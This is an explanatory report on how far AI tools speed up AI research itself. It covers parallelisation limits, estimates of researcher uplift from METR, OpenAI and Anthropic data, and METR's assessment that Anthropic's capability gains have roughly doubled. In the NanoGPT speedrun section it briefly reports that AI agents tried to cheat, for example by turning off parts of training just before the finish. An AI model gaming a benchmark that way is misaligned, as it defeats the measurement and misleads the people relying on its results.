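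A company may be able to run fewer copies of an AI system at a higher speed, a choice that employers of people don't have. Suppose the same chips could run either 1,000 AI researchers at normal speed or 100 at ten times that speed. The smaller, faster group would make twice as much progress if λ is 0.7 and four times as much if it is 0.4. Davidson has argued for this reason that a harsh penalty for working in parallel could increase the boost from advanced AI relative to human research. In practice, the gain would be smaller than in this example because running a model faster usually costs more per unit of work.

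### Could a million AI researchers work at once?

With any constant λ above zero, a large enough workforce can make progress as fast as we like. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over.

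Trammell therefore adds a second quantity to the usual model. Parallelisation technology is whatever allows people or machines to divide work, coordinate it and recombine the results. In the factory, an accurate simulator would count, since it would let many engineers test changes at the same time. In AI research, software that organises teams of AI agents does the same job. If we write P for the amount of research effort that current technology can put to use, the effective amount is

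effective research effort = min(E, P)

The usual model applies while E is smaller than P, but once E exceeds P, extra researchers add nothing until P rises. If a company runs a million AI researchers but can usefully coordinate only 10,000, research goes no faster than it would with 10,000. If P doubles every year and r is 1.5, software efficiency eventually grows 2.8-fold a year, even if the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold.

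That example is the most restrictive of the three outcomes Trammell considers. In it, automation may make technology grow faster but can't make its growth accelerate indefinitely. If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the limit makes no difference. Between these two cases, progress still accelerates indefinitely, but more slowly than the usual model predicts.

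No company could have enough chips to avoid the problem by trying everything at once, because a model with ten trillion parameters has far too many possible settings. Trammell calculates that even if each parameter could take only two values, storing every version on today's hardware would take far more space than light could cross in the age of the universe. A feasible research programme would still involve long training runs, in which each step depends on the one before. Extra chips allow more runs at the same time, but finishing a single run sooner requires better technology, such as faster chips.

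The usual reply is that AI researchers would coordinate much better than people. New copies can start with everything the existing ones know, and they can exchange code and experiment records without months of training. Trammell accepts this and expects that switching from human to AI researchers could greatly raise the number who can usefully work together. But this limit would rise only once, and a fast-growing population of AI researchers could reach the new limit too.

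Copies of one model also tend to share biases more than members of a human team do, so they may overlook the same ideas and repeat the same mistakes. In Trammell's example, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. AI researchers are currently much less varied than human teams, though developers may eventually be able to make them more varied than any human team. Good communication doesn't solve this problem, because copies that think alike can agree on a plan efficiently and still miss a better one.

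Past growth in research can't show where the limit lies. Davidson considered a similar limit on how many experiments can run in sequence, and largely rejected it because no field of science has yet reached a size beyond which more research was pointless. But human research grew slowly enough for methods of organising it to keep up, a view Trammell shares. An AI workforce that grew a thousandfold in a year would leave much less time for those methods to adapt. The ordinary penalty probably describes the thousands of people at today's leading companies well enough.

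Researchers could test the idea fairly cheaply. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Every group would start from the same point, which would help separate the losses from working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The longer paper behind the report also proposes studying whether past improvements to NanoGPT work independently or each depend on the last. Many people could have found independent improvements at the same time, but extra people would have helped much less if each improvement had to build on the one before.

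### Small teams near the frontier

DeepSeek and the early xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are often given as examples of small teams that came close to much larger rivals. A few hundred people nearly matching a few thousand would suggest that the extra staff contribute little, but reliable counts of research staff are scarce, and small teams can make up for their size in ways unrelated to λ.

A company with fewer researchers can compensate by using more compute, as xAI did when it trained Grok 4 with about five times as much as the similarly capable GPT-5. Under Greenblatt's weights, a company with a tenth of its rival's research staff but five times its experiment compute would have 58% of the rival's research effort if λ is 1, 85% if λ is 0.7 and 124% if λ is 0.4. Similar results from the two companies would therefore be compatible with almost any penalty for splitting research among more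 people.

DeepSeek is a more interesting case because it didn't have more chips than its American rivals. But a company that follows others can learn from published research and distil stronger models, and knowing that a method works saves it from trying many that don't. In an April 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI asked whether Chinese companies and developers of open models could compete with the frontier through distillation and talent.

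Copying can hide most of the effect of a larger workforce. Suppose two companies have equal compute and share no ideas, but one always has ten times as many researchers. If the return to labour alone is 0.6, the larger company's software eventually becomes four times as efficient as the smaller company's. With software efficiency tripling every year, that puts the smaller company about 15 months behind. If it can copy each discovery after six months, it is never more than six months behind, even if it does no research itself. The gap then depends on how quickly ideas spread, so it can't be used to measure how productive either workforce is.

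Even without copying, the size of the gap wouldn't be enough to determine λ. In the long run, the gap depends on r, which combines λ with φ. A small gap could therefore mean that the larger workforce wastes much of its effort or that ideas quickly get harder to find.

The famous small teams are also a biased sample. Many other small companies tried to build leading models but attracted little attention because they fell behind. The successful ones may have had unusually good researchers, or concentrated on a few products while larger rivals spread their staff over many. These cases show that a company can get close to the frontier without thousands of researchers, at least when others have gone first, but not how much faster it would have progressed with ten times the staff.

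## How much more research do people get done with AI tools?

If AI tools let every researcher get twice as much done, a company's research labour doubles without any hiring. Tools can also improve faster than a company can recruit, so they may soon add more labour than new staff do. But researchers now use AI for so much of their work that it is hard to know how much they would get done without it. Estimates for 2026 range from about 1.4 to 4 times as much work with AI as without it.

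### Two randomised trials

An early trial found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down. In the first half of 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do on their own projects, then randomly allowed or barred AI use for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

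The slowdown METR measured is out of date because the tools have since improved greatly. The gap between that measurement and what the developers believed still matters, because most later estimates rely on people's own judgement.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the original developers 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger.

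The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they held back certain tasks. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. For example, AI might make no difference to eight of a developer's tasks, which take 5 hours each, but shorten two others from 20 hours to 2. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will show no effect, although AI has cut the total from 80 hours to 44.

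METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some developers never finished the tasks they had to do without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps) was running, so they couldn't say how long each task had taken them. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or trials in which each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. These changes would reduce some of the problems, but finding people willing to give up AI gets harder as it becomes more useful.

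### Faster work and more valuable work

Between February and April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked instead about the value of their work, the median answer was that it was 1.4 to 2 times as high with AI, depending on the question's wording.

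Gains in speed and value differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour instead of ten has worked ten times as fast. But if the chart was never worth ten hours, the gain in value is much smaller than nine hours of the researcher's time. The gain in value can also exceed the speedup, as when AI makes possible an important project that nobody could have attempted before. The gain in value is closer to researcher uplift in the idea production function, but it is harder to judge.

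In one of the value questions, METR asked respondents how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them. The parallelisation penalty should have made these answers higher than the answers about how long the same work would have taken without AI. METR expected this difference but didn't clearly find it, so respondents may not have considered that work gets done less efficiently when it is divided among more people.

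These answers may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI. The median respondent estimated an uplift of 1.3 for March 2025. At that time, the developers in METR's first trial, who were mostly different people, were working more slowly with AI than without it. METR's own staff, who know about that trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. Two of them had results that were public, and METR concluded that both had overstated their gains.

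Anthropic's staff reported a higher figure, a median fourfold increase in output, in a company survey in March 2026. METR suspects that people answering such surveys estimate how long the tasks they now do with AI would have taken without it. They would then count the interactive chart as a full ten hours of work.

### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

Kwa tried to avoid self-reports by starting from how much code Anthropic's staff produce. Between April and June 2026, they added eight times as much code per person per day to the company's software as they had between 2021 and 2024. Coding is only part of research, so Kwa asked how much more research this increase implies if AI helped with nothing else.

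The simplest version is a Cobb-Douglas function for a single researcher's work:

research output = (code)^c × (other work)^(1−c)

Here c is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before they had AI. With this function, a researcher gets the most done by always giving coding the same share of the day, however fast it becomes. The amount of other work therefore stays the same, and if code output rises by a factor of M, the uplift U is

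U = M^c

With M = 8 and c = 0.5, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8. Kwa chose 0.5 for c because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable, but acknowledges that it is very uncertain. The uplift would be about 1.9 if c were 0.3 and 4.3 if c were 0.7.

Cobb-Douglas also assumes an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1. In this case, σ measures how easily extra code can replace a researcher's other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results, rather than how easily labour can replace compute. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation with a CES function. If AI makes an hour of coding h times as productive, and researchers divide their time in the best way,

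U = [c h^(σ−1) + (1−c)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = h^σ / U^(σ−1)

Nobody outside Anthropic knows h, but M is known, so the two equations give both h and U for any value of σ:

| σ | Coding speed-up per hour (h) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
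| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If σ is low, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster. To have produced eight times as much code, they would need to have become far more than eight times as fast at coding. If σ is high, they move nearly all their time into coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough. The two cases imply about the same overall gain in research, because the larger speed-up occurs when extra code is less useful.

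In the first row, Anthropic's researchers code 114 times as fast and spend only 3.5% of their time coding, which is implausible. Kwa concludes that σ is probably at least 0.5. Anthropic could narrow the range further by measuring how much time its staff now spend on coding.

The close agreement in the last column is partly a coincidence. Kwa shows that σ has almost no effect on the estimate when M is near e², or about 7.4, and 8 is close to that. If code output rose to 30 times its old level, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.5 for σ = 0.5 and 8.5 for σ = 2. The method will therefore become less informative as AI writes more code, unless someone measures σ.

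### Is the extra code worth as much?

The calculation so far assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. But AI probably speeds up routine code more than the difficult code that matters most. Kwa tried a version in which the speed-up for important code is only the cube root of the speed-up for routine code. If routine code used to take half of all coding time, the speed-up is 23 times for routine code and 2.8 times for important code, which lowers the uplift to about 2.5. Other plausible values for routine code's share of coding time give an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7.

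AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, ten developers wrote about 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI, though the margin of error was wide. If the same is true at Anthropic, useful code output rose only 4.4-fold, and the version with two kinds of code gives an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase. In late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, code per person was 2.5 times its old level, and it more than tripled over the next six months. Newer models would have to be far wordier than those of late 2025 to explain the later increase. But researchers who no longer have time to read the code may let it become more bloated.

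Much of the new code may barely be useful, which is a harder objection to answer. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR use AI to draw a diagram of every dependency in a project, and to redo all of a project's statistics for a single check. Nobody would have written this code by hand. The CES function partly accounts for this by making each additional line worth less than the last, but the actual value of code might fall faster than it does in the function.

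The model also assumes that people divide their time in the way that produces the most research. They may instead write more code because working with AI is fun or because their employer encourages it. In that case, the amount of code is weaker evidence of its value, and the uplift could be well below 2.

AI probably helps with more than coding. If it also makes researchers 1.3 times as productive in the rest of their job, the simple estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate for coding tools alone is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour, an uplift of 2.5 would make software progress about 1.7 times as fast if experiment compute stayed the same.

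### What OpenAI's researchers do with agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September, gives more detailed figures on how the company's researchers use AI, most of which measure activity. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent work a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the top tenth more than $7,000 worth. Agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked.

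Use has kept rising since. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) covers OpenAI's November update, which put median spending for October at $2,400 a day and average running time at 5.7 workdays per researcher. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Median spending roughly quadrupled in about two months, which is consistent with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Running time less than doubled, so part of the increase in spending probably came from more expensive models or from agents that did more in each hour.

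An agent that runs for 5.7 workdays hasn't done the work of 5.7 researchers. It may spend much of that time on a failed approach or on a task a person would have finished in minutes. The price is also a poor measure of value, because OpenAI's researchers don't pay it themselves.

The number of experiments per researcher is a closer measure of research output. In August 2026, it reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But OpenAI's compute had also grown a great deal, so its researchers could have run more experiments even without agents. Researchers may also choose experiments less carefully when setup is easy, and the count doesn't measure how many experiments led to a better model.

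Some informal evidence from OpenAI suggests that agents remove delays. Researchers used to post technical questions in an internal channel or bring them to other teams' office hours. Both now get fewer questions, and one team stopped holding office hours so it could spend the time improving its systems. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions have gone, so agents are probably answering many of them.

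Epoch AI looked for similar changes from outside by studying contributions to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It used language models to estimate how much effort each contribution would have taken a person, and compared this with the time between contributions. The results since the second quarter of 2025 are consistent with a growing speedup from AI. Epoch AI treats them only as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

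### How often do agents succeed?

The success rate on tasks that researchers delegate is more informative than running time. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimates that agents finished 23% without help in March 2026 and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers changed which tasks they delegated over this period, so the improvement may partly reflect better choices of task.

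Coding agents' estimated success rates vary greatly by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

To see why these differences matter, suppose a task would take a researcher three hours. Explaining it to an agent takes 15 minutes, and checking the result takes another 30. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand.

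| Agent's success rate | Researcher's average time per task | Time compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.0 hours | No change |
| 46% | 2.4 hours | 21% less |
| 79% | 1.4 hours | 54% less |

Delegation saves no time at a 25% success rate because explaining tasks and checking results takes as long as the successes save. Real researchers can do better by correcting an agent partway or keeping the useful part of a failed attempt. In the six months before the September post, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers can also do worse if they fail to notice that a result is wrong.

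OpenAI says it met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The success rates are compatible with this, but they also show how much human direction matters. High-level planning was a tiny part of researchers' use of agents. Researchers interviewed for the November update also complained about agents' research judgement and about "AI slop." They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

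Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The estimate weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If Claude took over 26% of the original workload completely and helped with nothing else, the same work would take people 74% as much time, an uplift of about 1.35. Time spent supervising would lower that figure, and Claude's help with other tasks would raise it.

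OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to its best agents. The median answer was 40%. If a team of 60 with agents gets as much done as a team of 100 without them, the agents are equivalent to having 1.67 times as many people. With a λ of 0.7, this parallel uplift is equivalent to everyone working 1.4 times as fast, which is lower than most of the other estimates. But the question was hypothetical, and people may value their colleagues for reasons other than three months of output.

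### What a 1% improvement costs

METR has also compared what people and agents achieve for the same money. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time on standard hardware from about 45 minutes to less than two minutes, through 82 successive improvements.

According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had a language model estimate the work behind each step. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, a 1% gain costs about $2,500.

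METR then let several AI models work on the problem on their own, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each had a budget of up to $10,000 for running the model and its experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 improved the record by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%.

METR summarises each result as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same gain. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Agents can quickly find a few cheap improvements, but spending more on the agents soon stops helping. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but considered most of them minor adjustments to settings. The agents also tried to cheat, for example by turning off parts of the training just before the finish.

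The comparison depends heavily on what human labour costs. At Anthropic's average cost of about $1.3 million per employee per year, an hour costs roughly $650, and 16 hours cost more than $10,000. If such an employee worked no faster than the volunteers, Opus 4.8 would have been cheaper even at the full $10,000 budget. Newer models would probably do better than those METR tested.

The speedrun measures a real research result, so it is more relevant to research value than counts of code or agent hours. But METR tested agents working alone, while researcher uplift is the gain to people who use them. A person could give an agent the cheap improvements and spend the saved time on harder ideas, so a model with a low expenditure horizon could still be quite useful.

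### Activity and research value

The available measures differ in how closely they track research value, and each has its own likely error:

| Measure | Result | What it captures | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code added per person at Anthropic | 8 times | Activity | Some code may be wordier or less useful |
| Agent running time at OpenAI | 5.7 workdays per researcher per day | Activity | Agents may fail or do unneeded work |
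| METR's second trial | 4–18% less time per task | Speed on submitted tasks | Developers held back the tasks AI helps with most |
| METR's survey, speed | 3 times | Speed on tasks people now choose | Some tasks weren't worth doing before |
| METR's survey, value | 1.4–2 times | Research value, by people's own estimate | People may overestimate their gains |
| Kwa's calculation | About 2.5 times | Research value, inferred from code | It depends on the coding share and on how useful the code is |
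| NanoGPT speedrun | 1–1.5% gain from the best agents | A research result | The agents worked alone on one small problem |

The measures of activity are the most precise and have grown fastest, but they are the easiest to misread. An eightfold rise in code implies an uplift of 2.8 under Kwa's simplest assumptions, and less if some of the code is given less weight. The two measures of value are closer together, and an uplift of about 1.5 to 2.5 at the leading companies in 2026 would fit both reasonably well. However, the survey covered mostly people outside those companies, and Kwa's estimate applies only to Anthropic.

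Uplift probably won't rise as fast as agent use. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time and limit further progress. By Amdahl's law, a researcher whose agents did half the work instantly would get through the same mix of work only twice as fast.

A better experiment would give the same researchers a problem like the speedrun with and without AI, and compare the improvements they find for the same total cost. METR thinks this would be very informative but hard to organise. Its second trial suggests that one reason is that the researchers who gain most from AI may be the least willing to work without it.

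## Has AI assistance made capabilities advance faster?

Researchers can get far more done without their company's models improving much faster, because labour is only one input to software and software is only one input to capabilities. Finding out whether AI tools have sped up capabilities requires measuring a company's models over time, including unreleased ones, and ruling out other causes. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic has come closest to doing this. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance was the main reason.

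### What METR saw

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on its assessment of Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR also saw measurements from training runs, Anthropic's own analyses of its speed-up and its forecasts for a future model. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and that Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

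METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information from the published assessment. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, because, it said, the information could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Full publication might not have settled the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders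 therefore have to take METR's judgement partly on trust, but they can examine the benchmark results behind it.

### How much faster the scores rose

Those results use the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 until then. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

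The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or how to model the difficulty of benchmark tasks. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fitted the data about equally well.

Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is an artefact. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the comparison with other companies' models could instead be distorting the result.

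The unreleased models help distinguish a lasting change of pace from a one-time jump. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one large leap with its Mythos models and otherwise progressed at the old rate. Including the newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a single leap less plausible.

Capabilities may still have both jumped and begun to advance faster. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matched the data well. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and score within two points of them, so dprkay takes them to be versions of the same underlying models. If so, they add less new evidence than two separate models would.

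METR considered the redacted evidence as well as the index, and most of the team settled on a speed-up of about 2x, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Progress may have been slower on open-ended work, as Naam's comparison with real tasks inside OpenAI suggests. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated (its models already answer most of the questions correctly), which makes further progress harder to measure.

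### Why METR credits AI

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It calls this a guess with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share. METR is confident, however, that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute.

The answer also depends on the date. METR thinks factors other than AI assistance probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025. This is plausible because models take months to develop, so the models of that period largely reflect work people did with weaker tools. By October 2026, Anthropic's researchers had used much better agents for long enough to affect several models.

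Some of the interviews support this explanation. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

A new training method could also account for much of the change. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a collection of posts begun that year, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on the public index started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, when they did so by about the same factor. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, which were not yet good enough, so Anthropic's may also have come from the same expansion of reinforcement learning, just later.

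This explanation fits the timing well and agrees with METR's view of late 2025. It is less clear whether reinforcement learning can explain why progress was still fast a year later, since the boost from it should eventually fade. If AI assistance is the cause, progress should stay fast or speed up as the tools improve. METR may have seen evidence that distinguishes the two explanations, but its reasons for the 80% figure are redacted.

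OpenAI's data could help test whether AI assistance has made capabilities advance faster. Its November post on research acceleration includes an internal capability index, the OpenAI ECI, among its measures of research output, alongside lines of code and experiments. Reasoning models already sped up OpenAI's progress in 2024, so a second, equally large acceleration in 2026 would be hard to attribute to the same method. OpenAI expects any acceleration in overall progress to be smaller than the growth in code and experiments, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

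### Anthropic's changing estimates

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it attributed the model's unusually large gains to human research. It said that AI had increased its overall pace of progress by well under a factor of two, and was speeding up engineering more than research judgement.

That attribution is about where the ideas came from, not how much sooner people found them. Suppose a researcher used to test three ideas a month and now tests ten with the help of agents. The researcher still comes up with the idea that works, but may find it months earlier. Anthropic can trace a model's gains to particular inventions and the people behind them, but it can't observe when those people would have made the inventions without AI.

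Mythos's size is another possible reason for the jump. Todd says the model may be about five times as large as its predecessors, and that Anthropic may have been catching up with competitors. A company that saves its compute for one very large model can produce a leap even if its training compute grows at the usual rate over several years. METR's finding about training compute suggests that model size is a poor explanation for the whole year's acceleration, but it may still explain the leap at Mythos.

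By August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up at a factor of less than two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, with a note that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private report's leading indicators and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. Anthropic, however, thought its own central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

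Whether the speedup is slightly below or slightly above twofold matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets it once capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it might soon reach this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

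METR's figure is inconclusive because it compares the past year with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which Brinsa notes may have been a slow period for Anthropic. If Anthropic had once sustained a pace 20% above that average without much help from AI, a speed-up of 1.9 would become about 1.6 by the policy's definition.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, for drawing too much from a small staff survey, counting a missing answer as a negative one, and overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR now thinks such a speed-up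 is happening.

### How much faster must the researchers be?

If AI has doubled the pace of capability gains, it must have sped up researchers by considerably more than twofold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, estimates the researchers' speedup in three steps.

The first step goes from capabilities to software. Training compute did not start growing faster, so software has to account for the whole acceleration. If software used to contribute a share s of the growth in effective compute (on a logarithmic scale), an overall speed-up of m requires a software speed-up of

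1 + (m − 1)/s

With m = 2, this gives 3 if s = 0.5 and 2.5 if s = 2/3. Cotra considers this range reasonable but widens it to between 2 and 3, because the overall speed-up may be below 2 and AI may not have caused all of it. Estimates of s are uncertain, however, and s = 0.45 would give 3.2.

The second step calculates the labour speedup from the software speedup. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute have equal weights in a Cobb-Douglas function and that experiment compute has stayed on its old trend. The speed of software progress is then proportional to the square root of labour, so for software to progress 2 to 3 times as fast, researchers have to work 4 to 9 times as fast.

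The squaring makes the result very sensitive to METR's estimate. The table uses s = 0.5 and equal weights:

| Overall speed-up | Software speed-up | Labour speed-up, with experiment compute on its old trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, so the labour speed-up could be anything from about 3 to 25 times. The labour speed-up needed for a threefold software speed-up also depends on the weight given to labour. It falls from 9 times to 7.4 with Greenblatt's weight of 0.55, and to 4.8 with a weight of 0.7.

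The assumption that labour can replace compute this easily may also be wrong. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, with equal weights on labour and compute, a threefold software speed-up would be impossible without extra experiment compute. So if software did speed up that much, either labour replaces compute fairly well or Anthropic also ran many more experiments.

Cotra's third step allows for ideas getting harder to find, which means researchers need a growing uplift just to maintain the new pace. Ordinary hiring doesn't help, because it was already needed to maintain the old pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of faster progress, the required uplift has risen to about 10.

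The idea production function gives a rough check. Suppose software efficiency used to triple every year, φ is 0.6, and software progress has been 2.5 times as fast for six months. Efficiency is then 3^0.75, or about 2.3, times what it would have been on the old path. Each further percentage gain therefore takes 2.3^0.4, or about 1.4, times as much research effort. Labour alone has to make up for this, so it must grow by a factor of 1.4^2, or nearly double.

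| Software speed-up | Labour speed-up at the start | Labour speed-up after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 2.5 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 22 |

A figure of about 10 is therefore consistent with Cotra's other assumptions, but the figure depends on how long AI has been causing the faster pace. With a software speed-up of 2.5, three months would require an uplift of about 9 instead of 12.

Anthropic's staff reported something similar in informal Slack polls, estimating that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people have overestimated their gains from AI before.

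Other evidence points to much smaller gains. Kwa's central estimate, based on Anthropic's code output, was an uplift of about 2.5 in the second quarter of 2026. Around the release of Mythos Preview, Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought even a fourfold uplift was very unlikely. The tools have improved since then and may now help with more than coding, but a rise from 2.5 to 10 within a few months would be remarkable. If experiment compute stayed on its old trend, an uplift of 2.5 would make capabilities advance only about 1.3 times as fast.

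### Did experiment compute do part of the work?

Extra experiments could explain the gap. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that experiment compute probably grew faster. When researchers produce more ideas and code, each additional chip for testing them becomes more valuable, so a sensible company would buy more chips or move some from other uses.

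Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's weights. If AI makes researchers U times as fast and the company expands experiment compute by the same factor, the software speed-up is

U^0.55 × U^0.45 = U

Researchers then need to be only three times as fast, instead of seven to nine times, to triple the pace of software progress. Kwa's uplift of 2.5 would make software progress 2.5 times as fast and capabilities progress about 1.75 times as fast, which is close to METR's estimate.

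On a logarithmic scale, faster researchers account for 55% of this combined effect and extra compute for 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of the post, explains how Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. The result is that 44% of the acceleration comes from AI, 36% from experiment compute, and 20% from other causes.

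Some of METR's interviews fit this account. One researcher felt limited only by ideas and compute, and no longer by code. METR also foresaw no significant shortage of experiment compute in the coming year, which would make sense if Anthropic could keep adding more.

The calculation assumes that each additional unit of compute costs the same as the last. Tadepalli accepts that this is probably false. Anthropic has to outbid other buyers for new chips, or divert chips from training and paying customers. The more expensive the next chip is, the less the company expands its experiments, and the more of the acceleration comes from faster researchers.

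Tadepalli calculates that AI would account for 80% of the combined effect only if the cost of an additional unit rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling of experiment compute. A much smaller increase is enough to overturn the claim that AI accounts for less than half of the whole acceleration. In the same model, AI's share rises from 44% to 50% if the cost goes up by 15% with each doubling.

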